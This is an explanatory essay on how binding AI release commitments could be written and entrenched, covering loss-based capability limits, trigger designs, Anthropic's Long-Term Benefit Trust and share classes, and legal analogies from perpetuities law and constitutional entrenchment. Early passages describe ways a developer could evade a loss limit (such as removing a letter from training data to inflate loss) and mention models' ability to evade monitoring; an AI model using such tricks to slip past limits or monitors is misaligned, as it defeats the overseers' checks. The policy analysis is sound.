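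Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and objecting to loss as the basis for a limit. Kaplan's main objection is that loss covers only pretraining, where a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage where rewards teach the model to solve problems and carry out tasks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

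The capability scores come from a competitor, but OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz observes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built nearly all of the reasoning models that followed.

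Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training in ways that worsen the score without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues suggest leaving the letter Z out of the training data. The resulting model could still be extremely capable, but it would assign a tiny probability to every word containing a Z. The loss on a word grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so a few such words could raise the average loss as far as a company likes. An auditor who knew about the trick could drop those words from the test, but would still have to look for other tricks.

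Even honest companies would struggle to compare their figures. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the first has a loss per token of 2 and a perplexity of about 7.4, while the second has a loss per token of 2.5 and a perplexity of about 12.2. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but companies would still have to agree on the test passages and keep them out of the training data.

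Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's further concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

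Some of this criticism applies to a cruder proposal than the one OpenAI made. Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, is hard to compare across companies and does not correspond to particular dangers. Kaplan's position is closer to Pachocki's than it may appear, since Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

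Neither has said much about what would lift a limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's essay ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, but does not specify where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. So the proposal has a numerical trigger and a vague condition for release. It also allows the limits to loosen as human abilities grow. If those abilities include what people can do with AI tools, each new model would raise the baseline for the next. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first proposal, but it would be fair if a signed agreement used the same words.

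### Four ways to write a trigger

A trigger can be a fixed number, a functional description of harm, a general standard or the decision of a named body.

| Trigger | Example | Precision today | Durability | Room for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | More than 50% dishonesty on MASK | High, if the scope is clear | Low | Train to the test, or dispute what it covers |
| Functional description | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon | Moderate | High | Exploit doubtful evidence |
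| Standard | "Adequate safeguards" | Low | High on paper | Large if the company is the judge |
| Named body | An outside panel decides | None until it rules | Depends on the body | Influence its members or withhold information |

Lawyers would call the fixed number a rule, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ mainly in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up thousands of times.

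By that reasoning, a standard should suit frontier AI, since there are few major releases and each differs from the last, but this depends on a court applying the standard. Judges have no stake in the outcome, and their past decisions help people predict what "reasonable" will mean. A company that applies a standard to its own models offers neither advantage.

Google's framework, for example, calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". After an update in February 2026, Google's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, then said that it had carried out additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been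 running on the newer model. The increase seems clearly material, but nobody outside Google had the authority to decide that it was.

A functional description holds up better because it names the harm, which does not change when the tests do. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, for example, depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred relevant specialists. People will still understand that condition in twenty years, but they may disagree about whether a given model meets it, and a company under pressure will interpret doubtful evidence as reassuring.

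A numerical threshold is most useful as a supplement to a description like this. The conditions should apply without further argument to any model that reaches the threshold, and they should still apply to a model below it that fits the description. A saturated or rigged test would then let fewer dangerous models through. The commitment should also state its purpose, so that later readers can tell whether it covers a coding model or an internal model.

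Somebody still has to rule on cases the text leaves open. Anthropic concludes that its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and would rather let technologists lead. An expert body could meet much of that objection by updating its tests without waiting for a legislature. No such body yet exists for AI. It would need access to models in internal use, because otherwise it would rule on automated research only after the research had begun.

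## Perpetual trusts and the limits law sets on them

A body that rules on cases a commitment leaves open must outlast the people who created it and keep doing the job they gave it. Trusts have worked this way for centuries, and for much of that time the law has limited how far into the future they can reach. Trusts also matter directly to AI, because one has the power to elect most of Anthropic's board.

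### How a trust works

A trust separates control of property from the benefit of it. Suppose a woman transfers a block of flats to a solicitor, who must pay the rent to her daughter for life and then give the building to her grandchildren. The woman is the settlor, the solicitor is the trustee, and the daughter and grandchildren are the beneficiaries. The trustee is the legal owner and can let, repair or sell the flats, but only for the beneficiaries' benefit. If he keeps the rent for himself, they can sue him, and a court can replace him or make him repay it.

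A trust has three protections that Anthropic's pause commitment lacked. The settlor cannot take the property back unless she reserved the power to do so. When a trustee dies or resigns, the successor takes on the same duties. The beneficiaries can insist on performance, which Schelling thought a promise needs and a vow lacks.

### The rule against perpetuities

Because a trust can bind people who had no part in writing it, judges had to decide how long the settlor's wishes should count. Their main answer was the rule against perpetuities, which English courts developed case by case between about 1680 and 1833. *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) describes how the rule worked and how American states later abandoned it.

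A future interest in property is contingent if something must still happen before anyone can say who will take it, such as a grandchild reaching a certain age. It vests once that uncertainty is gone. Under the rule against perpetuities, a contingent interest must vest, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect (a "life in being"). If the interest could possibly vest any later, it is void from the start.

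Suppose a testator dies in 2000. She leaves a fund to pay income to her son Adam for life, and then to divide the capital among those of his children who reach 21. This gift is valid because Adam was alive in 2000, which makes him a life in being. All his children will be born by the time he dies (the law allows for a pregnancy), so within 21 years of his death each of them must either reach 21 or die.

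If the age were 25 instead of 21, the gift would be void. Adam could have another daughter in 2010 and die in 2012, and she would turn 25 in 2035, 23 years after his death. Her own life does not count because she was not alive in 2000, and everyone who was alive then might have died by 2012. That possibility voids the gift even if Adam never has another child. His existing children lose their shares too, because the traditional rule treats a gift to a group as all or nothing.

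Under the common-law rule against perpetuities, the mere possibility of an event can invalidate a gift, however unlikely the event is. In a case that law students know as the fertile octogenarian, the law presumes that a seventy-year-old can still have a child, so a gift to grandchildren fails.

The odd length of the period has a better explanation than these results suggest. Dukeminier and Krier write that the heads of landed families wanted to protect their estates from incompetent sons. Judges thought a father could sensibly assess the relatives he knew but could know nothing about those not yet born. They therefore let his judgment govern for the lifetimes of the relatives he knew, plus enough time for the next generation to grow up.

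This reasoning applies to AI better than the rule itself does. People who write a deployment commitment know the systems of their own day and can reasonably guess at the next few. Their claim to decide what happens to a later system weakens as that system becomes less like the ones they studied.

The rule against perpetuities limits only how long ownership can stay uncertain. A trust may continue after everyone's interest has vested, and the rule does not control how trustees manage the property. It also does not apply to a company's safety policy or its promises to the public, because these do not give anyone a future interest in property. A court would therefore not use it to strike down a deployment commitment for lasting too long.

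Reformers began to dismantle the rule in the mid-twentieth century. In 1947, Pennsylvania told its courts to judge a gift by what actually happened instead of what might have happened. A uniform statute drafted in the 1980s went further and gave interests 90 years to vest, after which a court would rewrite any that had not. Its drafters chose 90 years because it was close to the average period under the old approach and easier to count than a set of lifetimes. By 2003, 24 states had adopted the statute.

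Dukeminier and Krier object that the limit of ninety years "is on its face a number and not a principle". Once the limit was a number, legislators could raise it without discussing its purpose. In 2001, Washington chose 150 years and Florida chose 360. The numerical thresholds in AI safety policies have the same weakness, since a threshold is easier to move if the text does not explain why it was chosen.

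### The case against the dead hand

Lawyers use the term "dead hand" for control by people who have died or no longer hold authority. The first objection to it is that the dead cannot learn, so a settlor who died in 1950 could not adjust her instructions when medicine, prices or her family changed. The usual reply is that she could appoint trustees and give them discretion, so that living people learn and adapt while serving the purpose she chose. This works, but giving the trustees more discretion leaves her with less control.

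Another reply applies to AI, because an earlier board decides before it has a launch at stake. What that board doesn't know matters most for factual questions, such as whether a safeguard works, and much less for how much danger to the public a company may accept for revenue. The case for a binding commitment is therefore stronger when it sets the acceptable level of risk than when it sets which tests and safeguards a company must use.

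Critics also object that the restrictions burden the living but no longer affect the dead who imposed them. Defenders answer that the heirs had no right to the property, so a gift with conditions leaves them no worse off than no gift at all. That may be true of the heirs, but restrictions on property also affect tenants, neighbours and would-be buyers. A generation that ties up its wealth for ever also denies later generations the freedom it enjoyed, a problem that Dukeminier and Krier call first-generation monopoly.

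With AI, this objection counts against hasty releases as well as rigid commitments. A company that withholds a safe and useful model deprives potential users of its benefits. But if it releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, it harms people who had no say in the decision, and withdrawing the model afterwards will not undo the harm.

The remaining objection is that perpetual trusts keep property away from people who would use it better. This was most persuasive when wealth was held as land that nobody could sell. A modern trustee can usually sell the assets and reinvest the money, so the property can change hands even though the list of beneficiaries is fixed. When Alaska and New Jersey abolished the rule against perpetuities, they kept a limit only on terms that suspend the power to sell.

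A withheld AI model is more like the old landed estate. Nobody outside the company can use the model, and it loses value quickly as competitors release better ones. The company can still release it later, but a two-year delay might cost the company most of the model's value.

These objections are strongest against detailed instructions that nobody can change and weaker against a lasting purpose that living people interpret, which is roughly the compromise the law reached for charities.

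### Why some trusts may last for ever

A charitable trust can last forever because the public will go on needing what it provides, such as a school or a fund for the poor. A public official can enforce the trust, and if its original purpose fails, a court can redirect the money to a similar one under a power known as cy-près. The exemption from time limits covers only the charitable part, so a gift that might pass from a family to a charity in the distant future can still be void.

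American states then allowed private trusts the same permanence. By 2003, at least seventeen jurisdictions had permitted perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts by abolishing the rule against perpetuities for them. Dukeminier and Krier identify the federal generation-skipping transfer tax as the main cause.

Wealthy families had long avoided estate tax by leaving property in trust for several generations, because no beneficiary who died during that time owned the property outright. Since 1986, Congress has taxed transfers that skip a generation, but it gives each donor an exemption. A trust funded within the exemption avoids the tax for as long as it lasts, so a longer trust saves more tax. State perpetuities law limited how long a trust could last, and a state that removed the limit could attract trust business from elsewhere.

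The rule against perpetuities had survived for more than two centuries, but it gave way once each state had reason to fear losing business to its neighbours. The states did not have to conclude that the dead make good decisions. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pause. Even a long-standing limit is vulnerable to this argument if it depends on one company or one state.

Even where the law lets a trust last forever, changing circumstances may defeat its terms. More specific and restrictive terms tend to be less durable because more changes can defeat them. A fund to train telegraph operators at a named college fails if either the trade or the college disappears, while a fund for education can survive almost any change in how people learn. A specific condition can still last a long time if its subject does. Release conditions for AI follow the same pattern, so fixed test scores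 tend to be less durable than broad standards.

### Purpose trusts and their enforcers

A trust meant to keep AI safe is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. English courts refused to uphold most purpose trusts because a trustee whom no beneficiary can sue is free to ignore the terms. They made an exception for charitable trusts, which the state can enforce, and tolerated a few small trusts for purposes such as the care of graves and animals.

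Statutes in places such as Delaware now allow purpose trusts more widely. They deal with the old objection that no one could enforce such a trust by letting the settlor name an enforcer, who can go to court without having any stake in the trust property. Whether the purpose is carried out then depends heavily on who the enforcer is, because one who gains when the trustees neglect it has little reason to complain.

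### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, after writing an earlier version into its investment documents in 2021. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped the company design the trust, gave the fullest public explanation from that time in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its purpose, like the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

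The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which has almost no financial value but lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said at the time that they would elect a majority within four years in any event. It wanted a simple structure while it was small and more checks as its effect on the world grew.

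The five trustees may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so each needs the others' support every year to stay.

Of the five original trustees of Anthropic's trust, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant. Almost a full generation of trustees had left within three years, while all seven of Anthropic's founders remained.

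The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research centre. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Others may consider Bernanke's experience of financial crises highly relevant. Either way, a group that picks its own successors can drift from its founders' concerns without anyone breaking a rule.

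According to Morley and colleagues, the company itself can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. Their list does not include members of the public, whom the trust is supposed to protect and who would suffer most from a dangerous release. This is an odd choice of enforcers, because the company and its stockholders have much more reason to sue if the trustees sacrifice profit too readily than if the trustees allow a profitable but dangerous release.

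### How stockholders could change the trust

Anthropic wanted the trust to be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but it expected to get some of the design wrong. The 2023 documents therefore allowed amendments. The trustees could change the trust with the stockholders' agreement or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a board majority, with the directors' agreement. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and its lawyers said it protected stockholders against the trustees.

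The required supermajority rose over time, on the theory that Anthropic would have less need to experiment as the technology became more powerful. This is a sensible way to entrench a new institution, because a fixed threshold would have been too high for the early years or too low for the later ones.

The reported thresholds, 75% and later 85% of the voting power, were each one of two routes. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a reference entry that a language model has checked against sources, one route before November 2025 required 75% of the voting power, excluding some classes of shares, and the other depended on majorities of founders' and preferred stock. The entry reports that the later rule required either 85% of the voting power or the support of 75% of the founders' voting common stock.

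The second route matters because people who want a change can use whichever route is easier. With an 85% threshold, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes can block a change. But they may not be able to block one made through the founders' stock, so the trust was less secure than the 85% figure suggests.

Before Anthropic published the details of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the LessWrong essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. In a later LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the charter in force in early October 2026 and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust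 agreement, which was then still private.

### Control after the share offering

Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026. Before the offering, it asked shareholders to approve special voting stock for its founders, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock.

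| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but no more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
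| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The trust chooses a majority of the board. The founders' 50.1% lets them elect the remaining directors and decide general stockholder votes. Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

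The founders' power under Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. This limit is much like the old perpetuities rule because it depends on people who were known when the arrangement began. The trust's power under Class T has no expiry date, like the perpetual family trusts that American states now allow.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the filing also describes how the directors will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms after the founders' stock disappears. Staggering the terms makes it slow to replace a whole board. If someone not bound by Anthropic's mission comes to hold Class T, the directors must still follow the company's public benefit provisions. Anthropic says such arrangements are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

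It is harder to establish who can now overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can do so together, but that is a commentator's summary, and the binding terms are in the trust agreement. Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements alongside the prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). According to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the employees' Class E stock carries votes on "specified protections", which fits Mowshowitz's account but does not confirm it.

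If he is right, the purpose of the failsafe has changed. In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers presented it as a way for stockholders to protect themselves against the trustees. Now it would belong to the founders, including the chief executive and the president, and to the people who work for them. Those two executives would then hold part of the power to overrule the trust, which elects most of the board that supervises them.

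If the old 85% threshold applied to general votes with the new shares, the founders could block any change with their 50.1%. To make a change, they would need another 34.9 percentage points from the 49.9% held by Class A, or about 70% of the Class A votes. According to Mowshowitz, they need their employees' support instead.

The employees could be a serious check on the founders, who could not act alone if enough employees refused. Many joined because they cared about safety. But they also own ordinary stock or hope to, and their managers control their careers. They lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so someone who leaves for another AI company in protest also gives up the vote.

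The best-known clash of this kind went badly for the people with formal authority. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls the episode to ask who could really stop a company like Anthropic. One case at another company is not enough to predict how Anthropic's employees would vote, but it is a reason not to assume they would side with the trustees.

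### What the trust can secure

The trust's main strength is its power to put people on the board whom neither the founders nor the investors chose. The trustees have no shares that would rise in value after a risky launch, and they can remove a director who ignores the public benefit. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees are also entitled to request whatever information is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, although the company may withhold some material, such as customers' confidential information. Anthropic must notify the trustees in advance of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so they have time to object through their directors.

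However, the right to elect a majority of the board gives the trust little control if the trustees leave seats empty. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. According to loops, the trust had then filled three of its four seats, and the other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie if he had no conflict of interest, so the vacancy gave him the deciding vote if the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three.

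The trust also appears to have lacked a working majority in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. Longterm Wiki dates the final stage of the trust's power to November 2024. But the trust gained another director only when Vas Narasimhan joined in April 2026, so its appointees seem to have held no more than half of the occupied seats in February. The trustees may have agreed with the withdrawal, and the policy required the board only to consult them, so the episode is poor evidence that they were powerless. It does show that the trust can remain intact after the commitment is withdrawn.

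The trust's stated purpose does not require any particular release condition. It would be consistent with the strict pause of 2023, the conditional policy of 2026 or something weaker still, as long as the directors believed they were balancing profit, the interests of people affected and the public benefit. Popular AI reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees can appoint directors who seem likely to refuse a dangerous release, but those directors may change their minds, and removing them afterwards would not undo the release.

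The trustees have more direct influence through their right to approve certain Risk Reports, but that right comes from the scaling policy, which the board can amend. To protect a particular condition, Anthropic would have to put it in the charter or the trust agreement and require the trustees' consent to waive it. The condition would also have to be worded so that it still applies as the technology changes. Even then, if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees could vote to remove the trustees' veto.

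## Entrenchment clauses that make a rule hard to repeal

A veto that trustees hold under a company's charter lasts only as long as the clause that grants it. People who write constitutions face the same problem and address it through entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than the same body's ordinary rules.

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes entrenchment from survival. Laws against murder have lasted because nearly everyone still wants them, whereas an entrenched rule would stay in force even after most people had stopped supporting it. A company may therefore willingly keep a deployment commitment for years without having entrenched it.

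### Ways to make repeal harder

The most familiar method is to require a supermajority. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and Anthropic's trust has relied on supermajorities of stockholders. A supermajority requirement protects a rule from small swings in opinion, but not when nearly everyone changes their mind at once, as a company's directors might when a rival releases a better model.

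A delay is a better defence against haste. In Norway, members of parliament must propose a constitutional amendment soon after one general election and can vote on it only after the next, according to the news site The Local (2014). In Greece, a new electoral law applies at the next election if two-thirds of parliament support it, and otherwise only from the election after that (Tsebelis, 2021, *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*). A bare majority can change the rules, but not for its own immediate benefit. A company could copy this by applying a weaker release condition only to models it has not yet begun to train.

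An entrenchment clause can also require consent from someone outside the body that wants to change the rule. California's constitution bars the legislature from amending or repealing a statute that voters adopted by ballot initiative unless the voters agree or the initiative allows it. The privacy law that Californians approved in 2020 lets the legislature amend it by simple majority, but only if the amendments further the law's purpose.

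The strictest entrenchment clauses ban any change to the rule. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) gives the example of a statute that "perpetually dedicated" land in Washington to Rock Creek Park.

Politicians can get the same result without any formal rule. Social Security, the American state pension, has no special legal protection from repeal. But Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it, and the programme created a large group of pensioners and workers who would fight to keep it. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment and describe three ways to do it. A government can strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents, change who belongs to the political community, or hand decisions to a more sympathetic body. For example, a coalition that wanted lasting limits on carbon emissions could create tradable permits, whose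 owners would lose money if a later government abolished the scheme. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines a related theory, in which successful social movements produce statutes that become entrenched along with the agencies built to carry them out.

If the law required outside testing of AI models, the testing firms would have a similar reason to resist repeal. However, releasing a model also gives people a reason to oppose its withdrawal, because customers build products on it and investors count on the revenue. A release can therefore become hard to reverse even without an entrenchment clause, which is a good reason to impose conditions before release.

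### Why the clause must protect itself

Suppose a statute bans bicycles from a park and adds that repealing the ban requires a two-thirds majority. In a chamber of 100 members, 55 now want to allow bicycles, and they need 67. But the two-thirds clause protects only the ban, so the 55 can repeal the clause by simple majority and then repeal the ban the same way.

Posner and Vermeule use this example to show why an entrenching clause must entrench itself. Adding a second clause to protect the first leaves the same problem, because nothing protects the second. Their solution is a single clause that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the clause itself. They also mention the legal scholar David Strauss's suggestion that a legal system might treat the two-step repeal as cheating, in which case the clause would not need to mention itself.

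Anthropic's rule that its trustees must approve certain Risk Reports has the same flaw as the original bicycle law, because the board can delete the rule by an ordinary vote.

Even a clause that protects itself can be evaded. To get around a ban on bicycles in a park, a legislature might redefine bicycles as two-wheeled vehicles made before 1900, tell the park police to concentrate on litter, or close the park and reopen it as a recreational area. Posner and Vermeule aren't very worried by these tricks, because courts already have to decide when a clever transaction violates tax law. But company release conditions usually have no judge to make that kind of decision. xAI in effect narrowed its own rule when it exempted a coding model from its limit on dishonesty, and nobody had the authority to overrule it.

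### Two clauses written to last

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, normally allows amendments that win two-thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. Its drafters had reason to think a supermajority was not enough. In March 1933, with stormtroopers in the building and many Communist deputies under arrest, the Reichstag reached the two-thirds majority required by the Weimar constitution and gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself.

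Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, often called the eternity clause, prevents any parliamentary majority from passing amendments that affect the division of the federation into states, the states' participation in principle in federal lawmaking, or the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state bound by law. The clause leaves the details open. Three states could merge to form Baden-Württemberg in 1952, for example, because the clause requires Germany to have states but doesn't protect any particular one.

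Such general wording leaves the Federal Constitutional Court to decide much of what the clause forbids. In 1970, the court upheld an amendment that let the authorities tap telephones without telling the people concerned and replaced review by judges with review by a body that parliament appointed. Five judges held that the clause only stopped parliament from abandoning the principles themselves, and three dissented. In the clause's first 75 years, the court never struck down an amendment under it. That may be because the clause deterred the worst proposals or because nobody made any.

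Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does not list itself among the things it protects, but most German lawyers hold that it protects itself by implication, much as Strauss suggests. Article 146 still allows these protections to end, because the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

The most durable clause in the US Constitution comes at the end of Article V, which provides that no state, "without its Consent, shall be deprived of its equal Suffrage in the Senate". The states can therefore agree to a change, but each can veto its own loss of equal representation. A small state is like Schelling's second party, who can either insist on a promise or waive it.

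If the proviso is read literally, one amendment could delete it and a second could give California more senators. Posner and Vermeule reply that the small states demanded the proviso as reassurance, and it would have been worthless if an ordinary amendment could remove it. A safer way around it would be to leave each state its two senators and transfer the Senate's powers to the House. The proviso has also lost some of its value without any amendment, because the addition of new states has reduced each state's share of the Senate from one-thirteenth to one-fiftieth.

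Article V also entrenched two other provisions, but only until 1808, including one that prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves. An entrenchment clause protects whatever its drafters agreed on, even if they were wrong, but a time limit at least restricts the damage.

### How long constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) collected the constitutional history of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They counted 792 new constitutions, 192 of them still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and only 19% were likely to reach 50. Constitutions lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe and about 12 in Latin America. In their follow-up book, they report that half of constitutions last 19 years or less.

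They wanted to know whether easier amendment helps a constitution survive. They first estimated how features of the amendment procedure, such as the size of the majority and the number of bodies involved, affected the chance of an amendment in a given year. They then used those estimates to score how easy each constitution was to amend, holding other conditions at their average. They used this score rather than the number of actual amendments because the political pressures that lead to amendment may also lead to replacement. Finally, they related the score and other risks to the chance of replacement using a survival model, which medical researchers use to study deaths.

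A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Allowing courts to review laws against the constitution cut the risk of replacement by about 43%, perhaps because judges could reinterpret an old text. A coup roughly doubled the risk. Longer constitutions lasted slightly longer, although the researchers had expected detail to make them brittle. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) identifies flexibility, specificity and inclusion as features that can help a constitution endure.

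Later work by two of the same researchers makes the result on amendment less certain. Tsebelis reports that Ginsburg and Melton examined 790 constitutions in 2015 and found that amendment rules did not predict how often countries amended their constitutions. How often a country had amended its previous constitution, which they used as a measure of its habits, was a better predictor. If the rules have little effect on amendment, a score based on them may not measure how easy amendment is.

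Tsebelis disputes the 2015 finding. He argues that past amendment rates don't measure culture, and that including them in the model hides the effect of the rules. He studied only democracies, 94 in total, and gave more weight to important amendments. Countries with rigid rules made fewer significant amendments, while countries with flexible rules varied widely. This variation makes sense, since people who can easily amend their constitution may not want to.

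A more basic difficulty in applying these results to AI is that Elkins and his co-authors measured how long whole constitutions survive, whereas a deployment commitment is a particular rule within a document. Their discussion of presidential term limits shows that a constitution can outlast a rule in it. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who wanted to stay in office kept their constitutions but amended them so they could run again. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments past their legislatures, so they oversaw the replacement of the whole constitution. Only Mexico, whose 1917 constitution commanded great respect, kept its one-term limit.

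Anthropic's scaling policy also does well by this measure because it has survived many amendments, even though one of them removed its commitment to pause. Making a framework easy to amend may keep people from abandoning it altogether, but the data do not show that easy amendment protects the terms they most want to escape.

### Whether one generation may bind the next

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation has the right to bind another. He calculated from European mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. He thought a power of repeal was not enough, because factions and corruption could keep a law in force long after a majority would no longer pass it.

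Madison replied the following February. If laws expired on a known date, he wrote, most property rights would expire with them, and "the most violent struggles" would break out between those who wanted to revive the old arrangements and those who wanted to change them. He also thought the living owed something for the improvements the dead had left them. And he argued that people who leave a law alone can be taken to consent to it. Without such tacit consent, each new member of society would have to agree to every law, including the rule that majorities decide.

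Jefferson's plan would have required a law's supporters to win a new vote every nineteen years, while Madison would have kept the law in force until its opponents won one vote to repeal it. Entrenchment goes further than Madison's general defence of standing laws because it requires opponents to win by a larger margin or wait longer.

Most constitutional lawyers think that an ordinary legislature may not make a rule hard for its successors to repeal. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the US Supreme Court considered an Ohio statute that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. The court allowed a later legislature to move the seat, holding that each legislature has the same power as the one before and must be free to meet the needs of its own time. Courts have made a partial exception for contracts, sometimes holding governments to promises that an earlier legislature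 made to private parties.

Posner and Vermeule think legislatures should be free to entrench statutes. They argue that a rule letting every legislature bind its successors would also treat all legislatures equally, and that earlier legislatures have more influence even without entrenchment because they act first. They also point out that nobody objects to sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A sunset clause stops a later legislature from keeping a law by doing nothing, just as an entrenching clause stops it from ending a law by an ordinary vote.

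In Posner and Vermeule's best example, a legislature that dislikes cyclists could replace the park's concrete paths with gravel, and a later majority would have to pay to restore them. If the earlier legislature may create that financial obstacle, they see no good reason to forbid a procedural one.

They also describe the benefits of entrenchment. A government may be able to borrow more cheaply if a later one needs a supermajority to repudiate the debt. Members of Congress may all agree that some military bases should close, but if each expects to give in when voters protest a local closure, they are better off handing the decision to a commission in advance. AI companies are in much the same position if they all want safeguards but expect to abandon them when a launch is at stake.

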